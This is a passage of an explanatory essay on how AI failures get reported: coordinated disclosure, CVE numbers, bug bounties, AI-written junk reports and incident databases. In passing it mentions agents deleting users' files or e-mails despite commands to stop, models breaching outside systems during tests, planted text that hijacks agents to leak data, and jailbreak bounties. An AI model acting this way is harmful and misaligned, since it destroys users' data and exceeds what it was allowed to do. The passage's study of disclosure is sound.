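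Different obstacles discourage different people. Asking reporters to describe what happened and attach a log discourages some people whose reports are mistaken. A hidden address discourages anyone without the patience or contacts to find it, and the threat of a ban discourages people who depend on their accounts, whether or not their reports are good. A company worried about receiving too many reports could publish one address and promise not to punish honest reporters, while still asking for a version number and a description of what happened.

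## Coordinated disclosure: how software flaws get from finder to fix

Software companies had these problems long before AI companies did. People who found security flaws didn't know where to report them, feared a lawsuit, or wrote to a company that never answered. Over about thirty years, finders and software makers have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Many companies also offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow these rules.

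### From a private message to a public number

Suppose Amira discovers that a backup program lets anyone who leaves the password blank see other people's files. On 1 March she writes to the security address on the maker's website and explains how to reproduce the flaw. She doesn't mention it on a forum, because a thief could use it before a fix exists. The maker should first acknowledge her report. OpenAI (2025), for example, aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. The maker's staff then check the flaw, judge how serious it is and start work on a fix.

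If Amira gets no reply within two weeks, she can report the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff contact the maker and any others whose products share the flaw. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the flaw 45 days after first receiving a report of it, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

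The flaw also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that began in 1999. The non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue with money from the US security agency CISA, and authorises software makers and others to assign numbers. A business that uses the backup program can look up the number to check whether its version has the flaw. In the last steps that CERT/CC lists, the maker publishes its fix and the CVE record, and the flaw is added to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. Amira gets credit for finding the flaw unless she doesn't want it.

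### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early 1990s, CERT/CC usually kept a flaw secret until the maker had fixed it, and some makers took a very long time. In 1993 frustrated security specialists started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw. They argued that makers would act only if customers knew about the problem. The makers' security staff also read the list, so a post there, unlike one in Ines's thread, usually reached someone who could fix the flaw. Makers objected that the posts gave attackers instructions.

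The compromise was to set deadlines for disclosure. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that CERT/CC would start applying its 45-day rule around 20 November that year. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, later chose 90 days. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, explains that if the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix.

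Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires. In November 2026, its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed that Apple had received several reports on 30 October and had until 28 January. A similar list for AI failures would tell Tomas, who assumes that somebody has already written to the company about Ines's folder, whether anyone has. Its entries would need more detail than Project Zero's, though, because an entry that names only the product could be about a different failure.

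### Whether publication speeds up fixes

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to see how quickly software makers released fixes. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the software's maker would release a fix on any given day, if it hadn't already, was nearly two and a half times as high. If that chance were 1 per cent a day before publication and 2.5 per cent after, half of all flaws would be fixed in about 69 days at the first rate and about 27 days at the second.

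Because this was not an experiment, the flaws that became public may have differed from the others. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had shared. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to fix than private ones, perhaps because finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and makers dealt with those first. In the blog's model, which adjusted for severity and other factors, private flaws took 35 per cent longer to fix, or 63 per cent longer in a revised version.

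The blog's interpretation of its results seems wrong. In the type of model it used, a positive coefficient means that the fix comes sooner, and its 35 per cent figure comes from a positive coefficient for private flaws. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that private flaws were fixed faster in 2001 and 2002 and more slowly in 2003. The model also explained little of the variation. The case for publication pressure therefore rests mainly on the original study, whose data are more than twenty years old. Neither analysis measured the effect a deadline has before it expires, which may be most of its effect.

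A deadline could also encourage people to report. In the volunteer's dilemma example, a large group stayed silent about 40 per cent of the time when observers expected the company to act on only half the reports it received. If a deadline persuaded them that the company would act on nine in ten, the group would stay silent about 22 per cent of the time.

### Agencies that had to accept reports

Binding Operational Directive 20-01 (CISA, 2020) requires US federal civilian agencies to publish a policy explaining how people can legally report flaws in any agency system that the public can reach over the internet. Agencies must also maintain the staff and procedures to support the policy. The directive doesn't require anyone to report a flaw.

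CISA then set up a shared platform to receive the reports. By August 2023 it covered 40 agency programmes and had received more than 1,300 valid reports, of which agencies had fixed about 85 per cent, according to CISA (2023). SC Magazine reports an average of 38 days to fix or otherwise address a flaw. CyberMaterial's *CISA Remediates 870 Vulnerabilities in 2023* (2024) summarises the next annual report, which covered 51 agencies and 7,058 submissions. Only 1,094 of those were valid, so staff had to read six or seven submissions to find each valid one.

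Without a count from before the order, nobody can say how many of these flaws people would have reported anyway. The figures do show that many outsiders will report flaws to a government office that gives them an address and permission. But most of them had probably gone looking for flaws, whereas Ines found hers by accident.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so in principle anyone can find its flaws. Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This holds only if people look at the code, recognise a flaw when they see one and tell someone who can fix it.

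Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypted the connections of a large share of the world's websites. One feature let a computer send a server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. The server didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive other data from the server's memory, including passwords. The flaw first appeared in a March 2012 release. A Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently about two years later, and both quickly reported it. OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April 2014.

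For those two years, the problem was that people weren't looking for the flaw. Thousands of companies depended on OpenSSL and could have paid someone to check it, but each could assume that others had. Attacks usually left no trace in a server's ordinary logs, so people who only used the library had nothing to notice.

The xz case is different because the flaw had visible symptoms. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a small compression library, for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker take over servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing a database, noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd warnings from a program that checks for memory errors. He traced both to xz, alerted the Linux distributor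 Debian, and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. Few production systems had installed the backdoored versions by then.

Other developers had also seen the memory warnings. They raised them with the project, where Jia Tan gave an innocent explanation and released a new version that avoided the warnings. This comes closer to a failure to report, since people saw something wrong but nobody outside the project heard that it might be an attack. In terms of the six steps, though, they failed at recognition, because they didn't know there was a backdoor to report. Freund, who did recognise it, told the distributors instead of the maintainers, so the usual rule of telling the maker first has exceptions.

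AI models now do some of the searching for flaws that volunteers didn't do for OpenSSL, which puts more strain on the people who receive reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes a CISA official who expected the number of reported vulnerabilities, already growing rapidly, to grow faster because of AI tools, and some of those vulnerabilities to be of little value. In response, CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. The companies must have a person check each finding, look for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix.

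Many open-source projects aren't well prepared for reports. GitHub recommends that each project add a file named SECURITY.md that explains how to report a vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) sampled 711 public requests and comments about this file and found that 79.5 per cent asked the project to add one. Someone who has already found a flaw can't safely describe it in public, so asking for the file is all they can safely do there. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues, 2025) examined 679 projects and found that e-mail was still the main way to report. Projects without the file also tended to score lower on a standard set of security checks. Adding the file might not make them safer, since careful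 maintainers probably both add the file and do well on the checks.

### Where AI flaws differ

Amira can demonstrate her flaw in a minute because a blank password either opens the files or doesn't, whereas Ines's agent deleted the notes in only 3 of 20 attempts. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. Telling the maker of a spam filter that it missed one message achieves little, but a reliable method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. For flaws between those extremes, a finder needs statistics. Suppose a company says its virus detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files, and a user who tests 1,000 files gets five. If the company's figure is right, five or more would occur by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But if the user collected the files from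 other people's complaints, the result proves nothing about the overall rate.

This is a difference of degree. Some ordinary software flaws also appear only occasionally, such as when two events happen in a particular order, and still get CVE numbers. Cattell and colleagues also accept that some AI outputs are so bad that a single example is enough.

Fixing an AI flaw can take much longer than changing a few lines of code. The developer may have to retrain the model, and the flaw can return in a later version, so a strict 90-day deadline for a complete fix is sometimes unrealistic. But the developer of an agent can often add a safeguard sooner, such as requiring confirmation before any deletion. CERT/CC's deadline already applies whether or not the maker has a patch or a workaround, so users at least get a warning. A company can also change a hosted model without telling users, and afterwards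 nobody outside the company can repeat the original test or see why the result has changed.

Software and AI are most alike when one flaw affects several companies' products. CERT/CC has long experience coordinating the disclosure of such flaws in shared code, but AI companies don't yet seem to use a coordinator in this way. In late July 2026, the security testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed it separately and that Google was last. A coordinator could have set one publication date for all four.

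Downloaded models are harder to fix than downloaded software. Neither kind of developer can recall old copies, but a software maker can usually send out an update. Even then, Willis (2025) explained when announcing Project Zero's new policy, users are safe only once they install it, and a fix in one company's component may first have to pass through another company's product. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one or a fine-tuned copy with the same flaw. Publishing a jailbreak for that model after 90 days gives attackers a method that may work for years. Waiting longer would help only if users were replacing the model in the meantime. Telling the makers of agent software first may be more useful, because they can restrict what a flawed model can do.

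Finders keep a flaw private so that attackers can't use it, but many AI failures involve no attacker. Nobody can exploit the fact that Ines's agent deletes the wrong folder. If she kept quiet for ninety days, other users would not be warned to back up their files, so she should post about the failure and report it on the same day. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It tells developers about security vulnerabilities in advance, much as software researchers do. It classes most of the problems it finds with models' behaviour and safeguards as behavioural flaws, and counts only the most severe and widely accepted safeguard weaknesses as security vulnerabilities.

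Most of these failures also stay out of the CVE catalogue because they involve no attacker, and the catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and refers people to other channels. OpenAI also generally won't reserve a number for a fault on its own servers. As a result, users have no common number they can use to group reports of the same failure.

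### A catalogue for AI flaws

The Software Engineering Institute, which hosts CERT/CC, was already considering this gap in 2021. In a talk titled *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, it explored what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. Cattell and colleagues instead proposed a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure. It begins with the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. The developer would expand the card to cover the whole system, stating what the system is intended to do and which known problems the developer doesn't plan to fix. A flaw would then be any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope.

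Ines would submit her instruction and the agent's response, and point to the line in the card that says the agent asks before deleting other files. The company would check that her examples show what she claims, then decide whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If it rejected her report, she could appeal to an independent panel, which could review the company's confidential data without showing it to her. An accepted flaw would get a public number like a CVE, and the company would rerun her examples on later versions in case the flaw returned.

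This gives someone like Ines more than software disclosure does, because when a software maker rejects a report, the finder can often only publish it and hope that others take it seriously. But the company writes the card, and if the company promises very little in it, hardly anything counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues describe the card for one of Mistral's models as too sparse for their process. They partly address this by counting a use as part of the model's scope once it becomes common, even if the developer never planned for it. Somebody would still have to pay for the panel and persuade companies to accept its decisions.

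Organisers tried out parts of the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for cash prizes. To win, participants had to show that the model's public documentation needed a change. Members of the institute's safety programme judged the reports, so the developer had more control than Cattell and colleagues wanted. The trial also drew people who had come to hack, so it can't show how many ordinary users would file a report with statistics attached.

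Later in 2024, *Building Trust* (2024) called for a neutral body to assign numbers to AI safety problems, but no such catalogue seems to have come into general use. Other parts of the process have developed further. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes a CISA guide, produced with contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, that includes checklists for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and attacks. In September 2026 OpenAI also began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues, though it is internal (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

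FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, is more useful to a forum member because, according to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's staff can assign a CVE number to a flaw reported through it or publish a notice. The form accepts failures with no attacker, although those don't fit CVE's definition of a vulnerability. Its designers also found that recipients want to know whether a flaw is already public, since that affects how urgently they must act. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT's and Google's included that question.

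## Bug bounties: paying people to report

Even if Ines had a good form and knew where to send it, she would spend an evening on her report and get nothing for it. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has run one since 2004. Most large software companies now run them too, but nearly all pay only for security flaws.

### Adding a reward to the game

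Suppose the company pays a reward r to one reporter, chosen at random if several people report, in a volunteer's dilemma with N observers, a benefit b and a cost c. Real bounties usually pay whoever reports first, but the effect is much the same if nobody knows in advance who that will be.

Let q again be the chance that an observer stays silent. The company pays somebody with probability 1 − q^N, and each observer is equally likely to be the one, so any given observer wins with probability (1 − q^N)/N. Only people who report can win, so a reporter's own chance is that figure divided by 1 − q. Reporting and staying silent are then equally good when

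b × q^(N−1) + r × (1 − q^N) / (N(1 − q)) = c.

The first term is the benefit of a fix multiplied by the chance that nobody else reports. The second is the average reward. With a hundred observers, b = 10 and c = 2, the formula gives these results.

| Reward | Chance that each one reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.1 | 11% |
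| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1 | 4% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 5.1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 10 | 0.003% |

A reward of 20 points means someone almost always reports the failure, but ten people now report it when one would be enough. Together they put in 20 points of effort competing for 20 points of reward. The same happens whenever the reward is large enough to make silence rare. The average number of reports is then about r/c, the reward divided by the effort each report takes, so the total effort is about equal to the reward.

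Duplicate reports waste less effort than they seem to. With a reward of 20, the group's total after subtracting everybody's effort is 980 points, compared with 800 when there is no reward and 998 when one person reliably reports. The total is highest with a reward of about 12. Above that, the effort spent on extra duplicates outweighs the benefit of making it more likely that someone reports. These totals leave out the work of the staff, who have to read ten reports instead of one or two.

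A reward also helps when reporting is more trouble than a fix is worth to any one observer. With c = 12 and b = 10, nobody reports without payment. A reward of 20 brings in 1.6 reports on average and cuts the probability of no report to 20 per cent. But a reward won't get reports from people who don't recognise the failure, unless it makes them look harder.

Duplicate reports are more useful for AI failures than for ordinary software flaws, because they show that a problem recurs. A company that wants them could split the reward equally among everyone who reports the failure independently. Each reporter's average payment would be the same as in the draw, so the formula predicts the same number of reports, but every reporter would be paid something.

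### What Chrome and Firefox got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the standard early study, compared the bounties for Google's Chrome browser and Mozilla's Firefox. Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190, according to *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive* (Greenberg, 2013). The average reward was about $1,160 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Softpedia quotes the study's finding that Chrome's programme identified more than three times as many bugs for about the same money.

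Chrome's rewards came to $485 a day and Firefox's to $658. Network Computing quotes the researchers' estimate that one developer on a browser's security team would cost about $500 a day, so each programme cost about as much as a single employee. This comparison leaves out the time employees spent checking every report, including those that earned no reward.

People who look for bugs in the hope of a bounty do much of the work unpaid. In 2025 the security company Sophos paid $59,400 for about 52 reports, or over $1,100 per report. But about 420 people took part, so they earned around $140 each on average, and most must have earned nothing. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) notes that hunters can't be sure what their findings will earn and are often disappointed by how programmes respond.

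### Who responds to higher rewards

*Hacking for Good*, a study of reports made through HackerOne, estimates a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so a company that raises its rewards by 10 per cent can expect only 1 to 2 per cent more reports.

Higher rewards seem to increase the number of exceptionally good reports much more than the number of confirmed vulnerabilities overall. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the six months after the change with the preceding year and a half. Confirmed vulnerabilities rose from about 35 a month to about 48, but a stricter test for a jump at the moment of the change could not rule out chance. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while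 the average payment for them rose about two and a half times. The average payment for high-severity flaws more than tripled, but their number rose by only 55 per cent. There was no significant change in two Google programmes that kept their old rewards.

The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same. The extra reports came from existing participants, who turned to more valuable targets, and from a few very productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues infer that there are two kinds of participant. Professionals hunt bugs for income and go where the pay is better. "Incidental" researchers, the majority, come across a bug while using a product or hunt as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but a larger reward hardly changes what they do. This interpretation fits the steady number of newcomers, but the data don't show why anybody took part.

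Ines is an incidental researcher. If this account is right, raising the bounty from nothing to $100 might persuade her to report the folder. Raising it from $1,000 to $10,000 would mostly attract professionals, who weren't in her thread.

Professional bug hunters also have good reason to leave a programme for a newly launched one. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that, with each bug discovered, the chance of finding another falls faster than the payoff rises. *Hacking for Good* found that new programmes draw reports away from existing ones. In AI, hunters probably concentrate on the newest models, although many people keep running a downloaded model for years after its release.

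### Reports that cost nothing to write

In the game, everyone who reports has seen a real failure, but a reward also attracts people who haven't. They have a reason to send a doubtful report whenever the reward, multiplied by the chance that the company accepts the report, is worth more to them than the time it takes to write. If the reward is $500 and the chance is 1 per cent, a report earns the sender $5 on average. Few people would spend an evening writing a report for $5, but someone with a language model can produce one in two minutes.

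This happened to curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Junk reports written with AI intensified during 2025. Curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. According to LWN, Stenberg also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and publicly shamed them, which helped a little. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

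People kept sending reports without the money. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all were written with AI, but they had become much better. Of these reports, 15 or 16 per cent described a real vulnerability, about the same proportion as the US agencies found among the reports they received.

Better AI tools probably explain most of the decline in junk reports, though ending the payments may also have driven away some of the people who sent them. The tools were improving over the same months, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The case is better evidence that people will report software flaws without a reward once finding them becomes easy.

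Good reports can overwhelm a project too. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many, Stenberg said, as in two months two years earlier. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) says he spent his days almost entirely on checking claims and writing fixes, and that his spouse voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and knew of no harm from it, though it was too early to be sure. In the autumn, according to Stenberg's blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), somebody reported curl's first flaw rated "high" since 2023, and the project brought forward a release because of it. By then curl had paid no bounties for more than half a year.

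Larger organisations also changed their programmes. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments but still credits people who report valid flaws (heise online, *Due to AI*). Nextcloud accepts only findings that the sender has checked by hand and can prove with screenshots. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple capped open reports in August after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).

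On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Google explained that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It had already tightened the rules in March, after receiving reports that described impossible attacks or real mistakes in code that never runs. SecurityWeek reports that Google has also cut its standard rewards for Chrome and now asks for a short proof that the bug exists instead of a long description.

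A limit on how many open reports each person may have would hardly affect someone like Ines, who sends perhaps one a year, but it would stop someone who sends fifty guesses a day. A private scheme shuts her out unless somebody invites her. Google's demand for a short, working proof suits a flaw that appears every time, but hers appears only some of the time.

### What AI companies pay for

While Google was closing part of its programme, OpenAI raised the maximum payout of its security bounty to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) puts the usual maximum for a critical flaw in a main product at $30,000, rising to $100,000 for exceptional finds. OpenAI also pays bonuses to loyal participants, which will mostly go to professionals.

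In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty, which comes closer to covering AI failures in general. OpenAI says it accepts problems that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities. One example is text planted by an attacker that reliably takes control of someone's agent and makes it leak data. SecurityWeek lists others, including forbidden actions that OpenAI's agents take at scale on the company's own website, and "other harmful actions" by its products. The top reward is $7,500, for a serious problem that the finder can consistently reproduce, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The report must also recommend a remedy.

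The exclusions are broad. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks and other ways around the content rules that do no demonstrable harm, such as getting the model to be rude. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that it also excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

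If OpenAI had made Ines's agent, the deletion of her notes might count as a harmful action, but she would probably earn nothing for reporting it. She can't reproduce the deletion consistently and doesn't know how to fix it, and OpenAI could well call it widely known because three people in the thread had already seen the same thing. The moderator of DSEWiki would also have had a doubtful case, since the agents there were filling a website that didn't belong to OpenAI.

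OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in separate contests. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a prompt that worked on five questions. People had to apply to take part, so these contests pay selected specialists to look for one kind of flaw and don't give forum members a way to report failures that have already happened.

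Wang and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have also started bounties that cover AI. Google paid over $17 million across all its bounties in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Anthropic wants researchers to notify it before they publish. That suits flaws an attacker could use, but someone who kept quiet about a failure like Ines's to protect a payment would leave other users unwarned.

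Companies pay for reports of security flaws, selected jailbreaks and a narrow range of harmful actions by agents, but hardly ever for reports of ordinary misbehaviour. The 2024 trial at DEF CON was an exception because participants could win cash by showing that a model's documentation needed correcting.

Paying $50 for each failure could cost a company a million dollars a day, because even a rare failure can happen 20,000 times a day in a popular product. People could also earn more by repeating the same request until the model failed again. The company could avoid both problems by paying once per flaw, but somebody would first have to work out which failures have the same cause.

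### Does money drive out goodwill?

Offering a bounty may discourage someone who would have reported a failure to help other users. A $50 payment can make an evening's work seem badly paid, and a rejected claim can feel like an insult. People who see a failure may also assume that professional bug hunters are already dealing with it, and leave it to them.

In the game, all hundred observers stay silent 20 per cent of the time without a reward, and 4 per cent of the time with a reward of 5. Suppose the reward makes them care less about strangers, so that b falls from 10 to 3. Silence then rises only to 7 per cent, because the money still attracts reports. But if the company stops paying and the goodwill doesn't return, silence rises to 66 per cent. A small company that might run out of money should therefore think carefully before it starts a bounty.

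The evidence doesn't suggest the effect is this strong. The online workers in the field experiment were much more likely to continue when they could earn a bonus for their own work, so the prospect of pay did not discourage people overall. Reports to curl increased after its bounty ended. Neither case is conclusive for a forum, because the workers were already being paid and curl's reporters had much better tools than before. Payment may also matter less than regular communication, as the 2016 US survey of security researchers suggested.

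### Hunters and chance witnesses

Bounties reward people who look for flaws, but most failures described on a forum happened to people who were trying to do something else. Excluding widely known problems makes this worse. The exclusion keeps a company from paying repeatedly for the same flaw, but a long thread of people with the same complaint makes a problem widely known. Nobody can then earn anything by reporting it, even if the company has never heard of it.

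A company could pay for such reports if it excluded only problems it had already recorded. A hunter could then read Ines's thread, reproduce the deletion, work out how often it happens and send a proper report. Professionals are better at this work than Ines, and they could easily find leads on forums. The company could pay part of the reward to the person who first described the failure in public, which would give people a reason to post details such as the version number. It would have to watch for people using two accounts to claim both parts of the reward.

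If incidental researchers need only enough to cover their effort, a company could also pay everyone the same modest sum for the first useful report of any flaw, security-related or not, and keep its large rewards for professionals. No large AI company seems to have tried this, and it would attract many machine-written reports unless the company could check them easily. For a hosted model, the company could require a session number and pay only if the failure appears in its own logs.

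### Projects with nobody to pay

Ines's agent might include a volunteer's add-on or a fine-tuned model that somebody uploaded for free. Neither creator is likely to offer a reward. The usual response is a fund pooled by companies that depend on free software. The best-known is the Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs and software companies finance. It has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Under HackerOne's published rules (2026), 80 per cent of each reward went to the finder and 20 per cent to the project. Only the first reporter was eligible, and only after the project had fixed and publicly disclosed the flaw.

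The fund stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne said AI had made flaws easier to find, but open-source projects' capacity to fix them had not kept up. Node.js, which lets people run JavaScript programs on servers, had relied on the fund since 2016. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that Node.js is a volunteer project with no budget of its own, so its bounty stopped too. The project still accepts reports.

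A fund for AI failures could give a larger share to the people who check reports and fix the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a maintainer takes three hours to check each report and the reward for a real flaw is $500. If fewer than one in six reports is valid, the maintainer spends over 18 hours for every real flaw, and a fifth of the reward pays less than $6 an hour. Paying maintainers for each report they check, rather than each flaw they fix, would at least cover the time they spend on invalid reports.

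Somebody still has to pay into the fund, and every company that uses the software would benefit even if only the others paid. During its July pause, the curl project promised that paying customers would still get support. That might have led worried companies to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that companies were not worried, but some may also have expected others to keep the project going.

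The Internet Bug Bounty's rule of paying only after a fix would also work badly for downloaded models. The volunteer who fine-tuned Ines's model may have stopped answering messages a year ago, in which case no fix will come and the person who reports the failure won't be paid. A fund could instead pay once an independent tester has reproduced the failure and the hosting site has put a warning on the model's page. The original developer and the hosting site would be the most obvious contributors to the fund, because both gain when people trust the models they download.

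## Incident databases: a public record anyone can add to

No such fund for AI failures seems to exist yet, but Ines can already send her case to a public incident database, which collects accounts of failures in many companies' products. She can do this even if the volunteer who fine-tuned her model never answers.

A database also shows whether anyone has reported a failure. Tomas can't look into a company's inbox, but he can search a public list, and if the failure still isn't there after a week, he knows that leaving the job to others hasn't worked. With b = 10 and c = 2, if a hundred observers all checked back a week later and played the volunteer's dilemma again, the probability that nobody reports the failure would fall from about 20 to 4 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because people who expect a second chance have more reason to wait at first, and many never return to the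 thread.

Repeated failures become visible too, since the three people in Ines's thread who had the same problem could add entries of their own.

Ines gains almost nothing from an entry, because the database pays no reward and can't order a fix. Having somewhere to send the report cuts her cost from 2 points to 1.4, and the probability that the whole group stays silent to 14 per cent, provided the company still learns of the failure. If the company acts on only half of what appears in the database, b falls to 5, and a group that wrote only to the database would stay silent about 28 per cent of the time. Sending the same report to both the database and the company would help. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the FLARE-AI form can forward a report to incident databases, developers and hosting sites.

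### From a web address to a numbered entry

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet kept by Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, and now belongs to the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors call each source document, usually a news article, a "report", and one incident can have several. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Editors added 148 incidents from May to July, bringing the incident numbers up to 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

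Anyone can fill in the submission form, which has fields for the web address, title, author, date and full text of a public source. Editors then ask five questions, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped to cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. If the source describes a known event, an editor attaches it to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the user or organisation that deployed the system, and whoever suffered the harm.

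Ines could cite her forum thread as the source, though editors rank first-hand social media posts last among the four kinds of source they prefer. They use such a post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. She would have more trouble showing harm, because she lost an hour and editors exclude routine inconvenience. They might count the deletion as a near miss, since her backup, which was separate from the agent, prevented a worse loss.

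The database does include a similar case, Incident 1542, in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the e-mails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. Yue's job probably helped the story get news coverage.

Editors file a danger as an "issue" if it hasn't yet led to a specific harmful event. The category comes from *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), which described a backlog of useful submissions that didn't qualify as incidents. A "variant" is a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If the three people in the thread used the same agent as Ines, their deletions could be variants of hers.

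Nobody seems to have counted how many entries come from witnesses. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most people who submit to the database do so once, while a handful have submitted hundreds of documents each, and the most active are or were its editors. Much of the material therefore probably comes from people who work on the database, even though anyone can submit. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents from three public databases, all involving children. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, rather than the child. Adults may report their own incidents more often, since children are unlikely to know that such databases exist.

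### Software that reads the news

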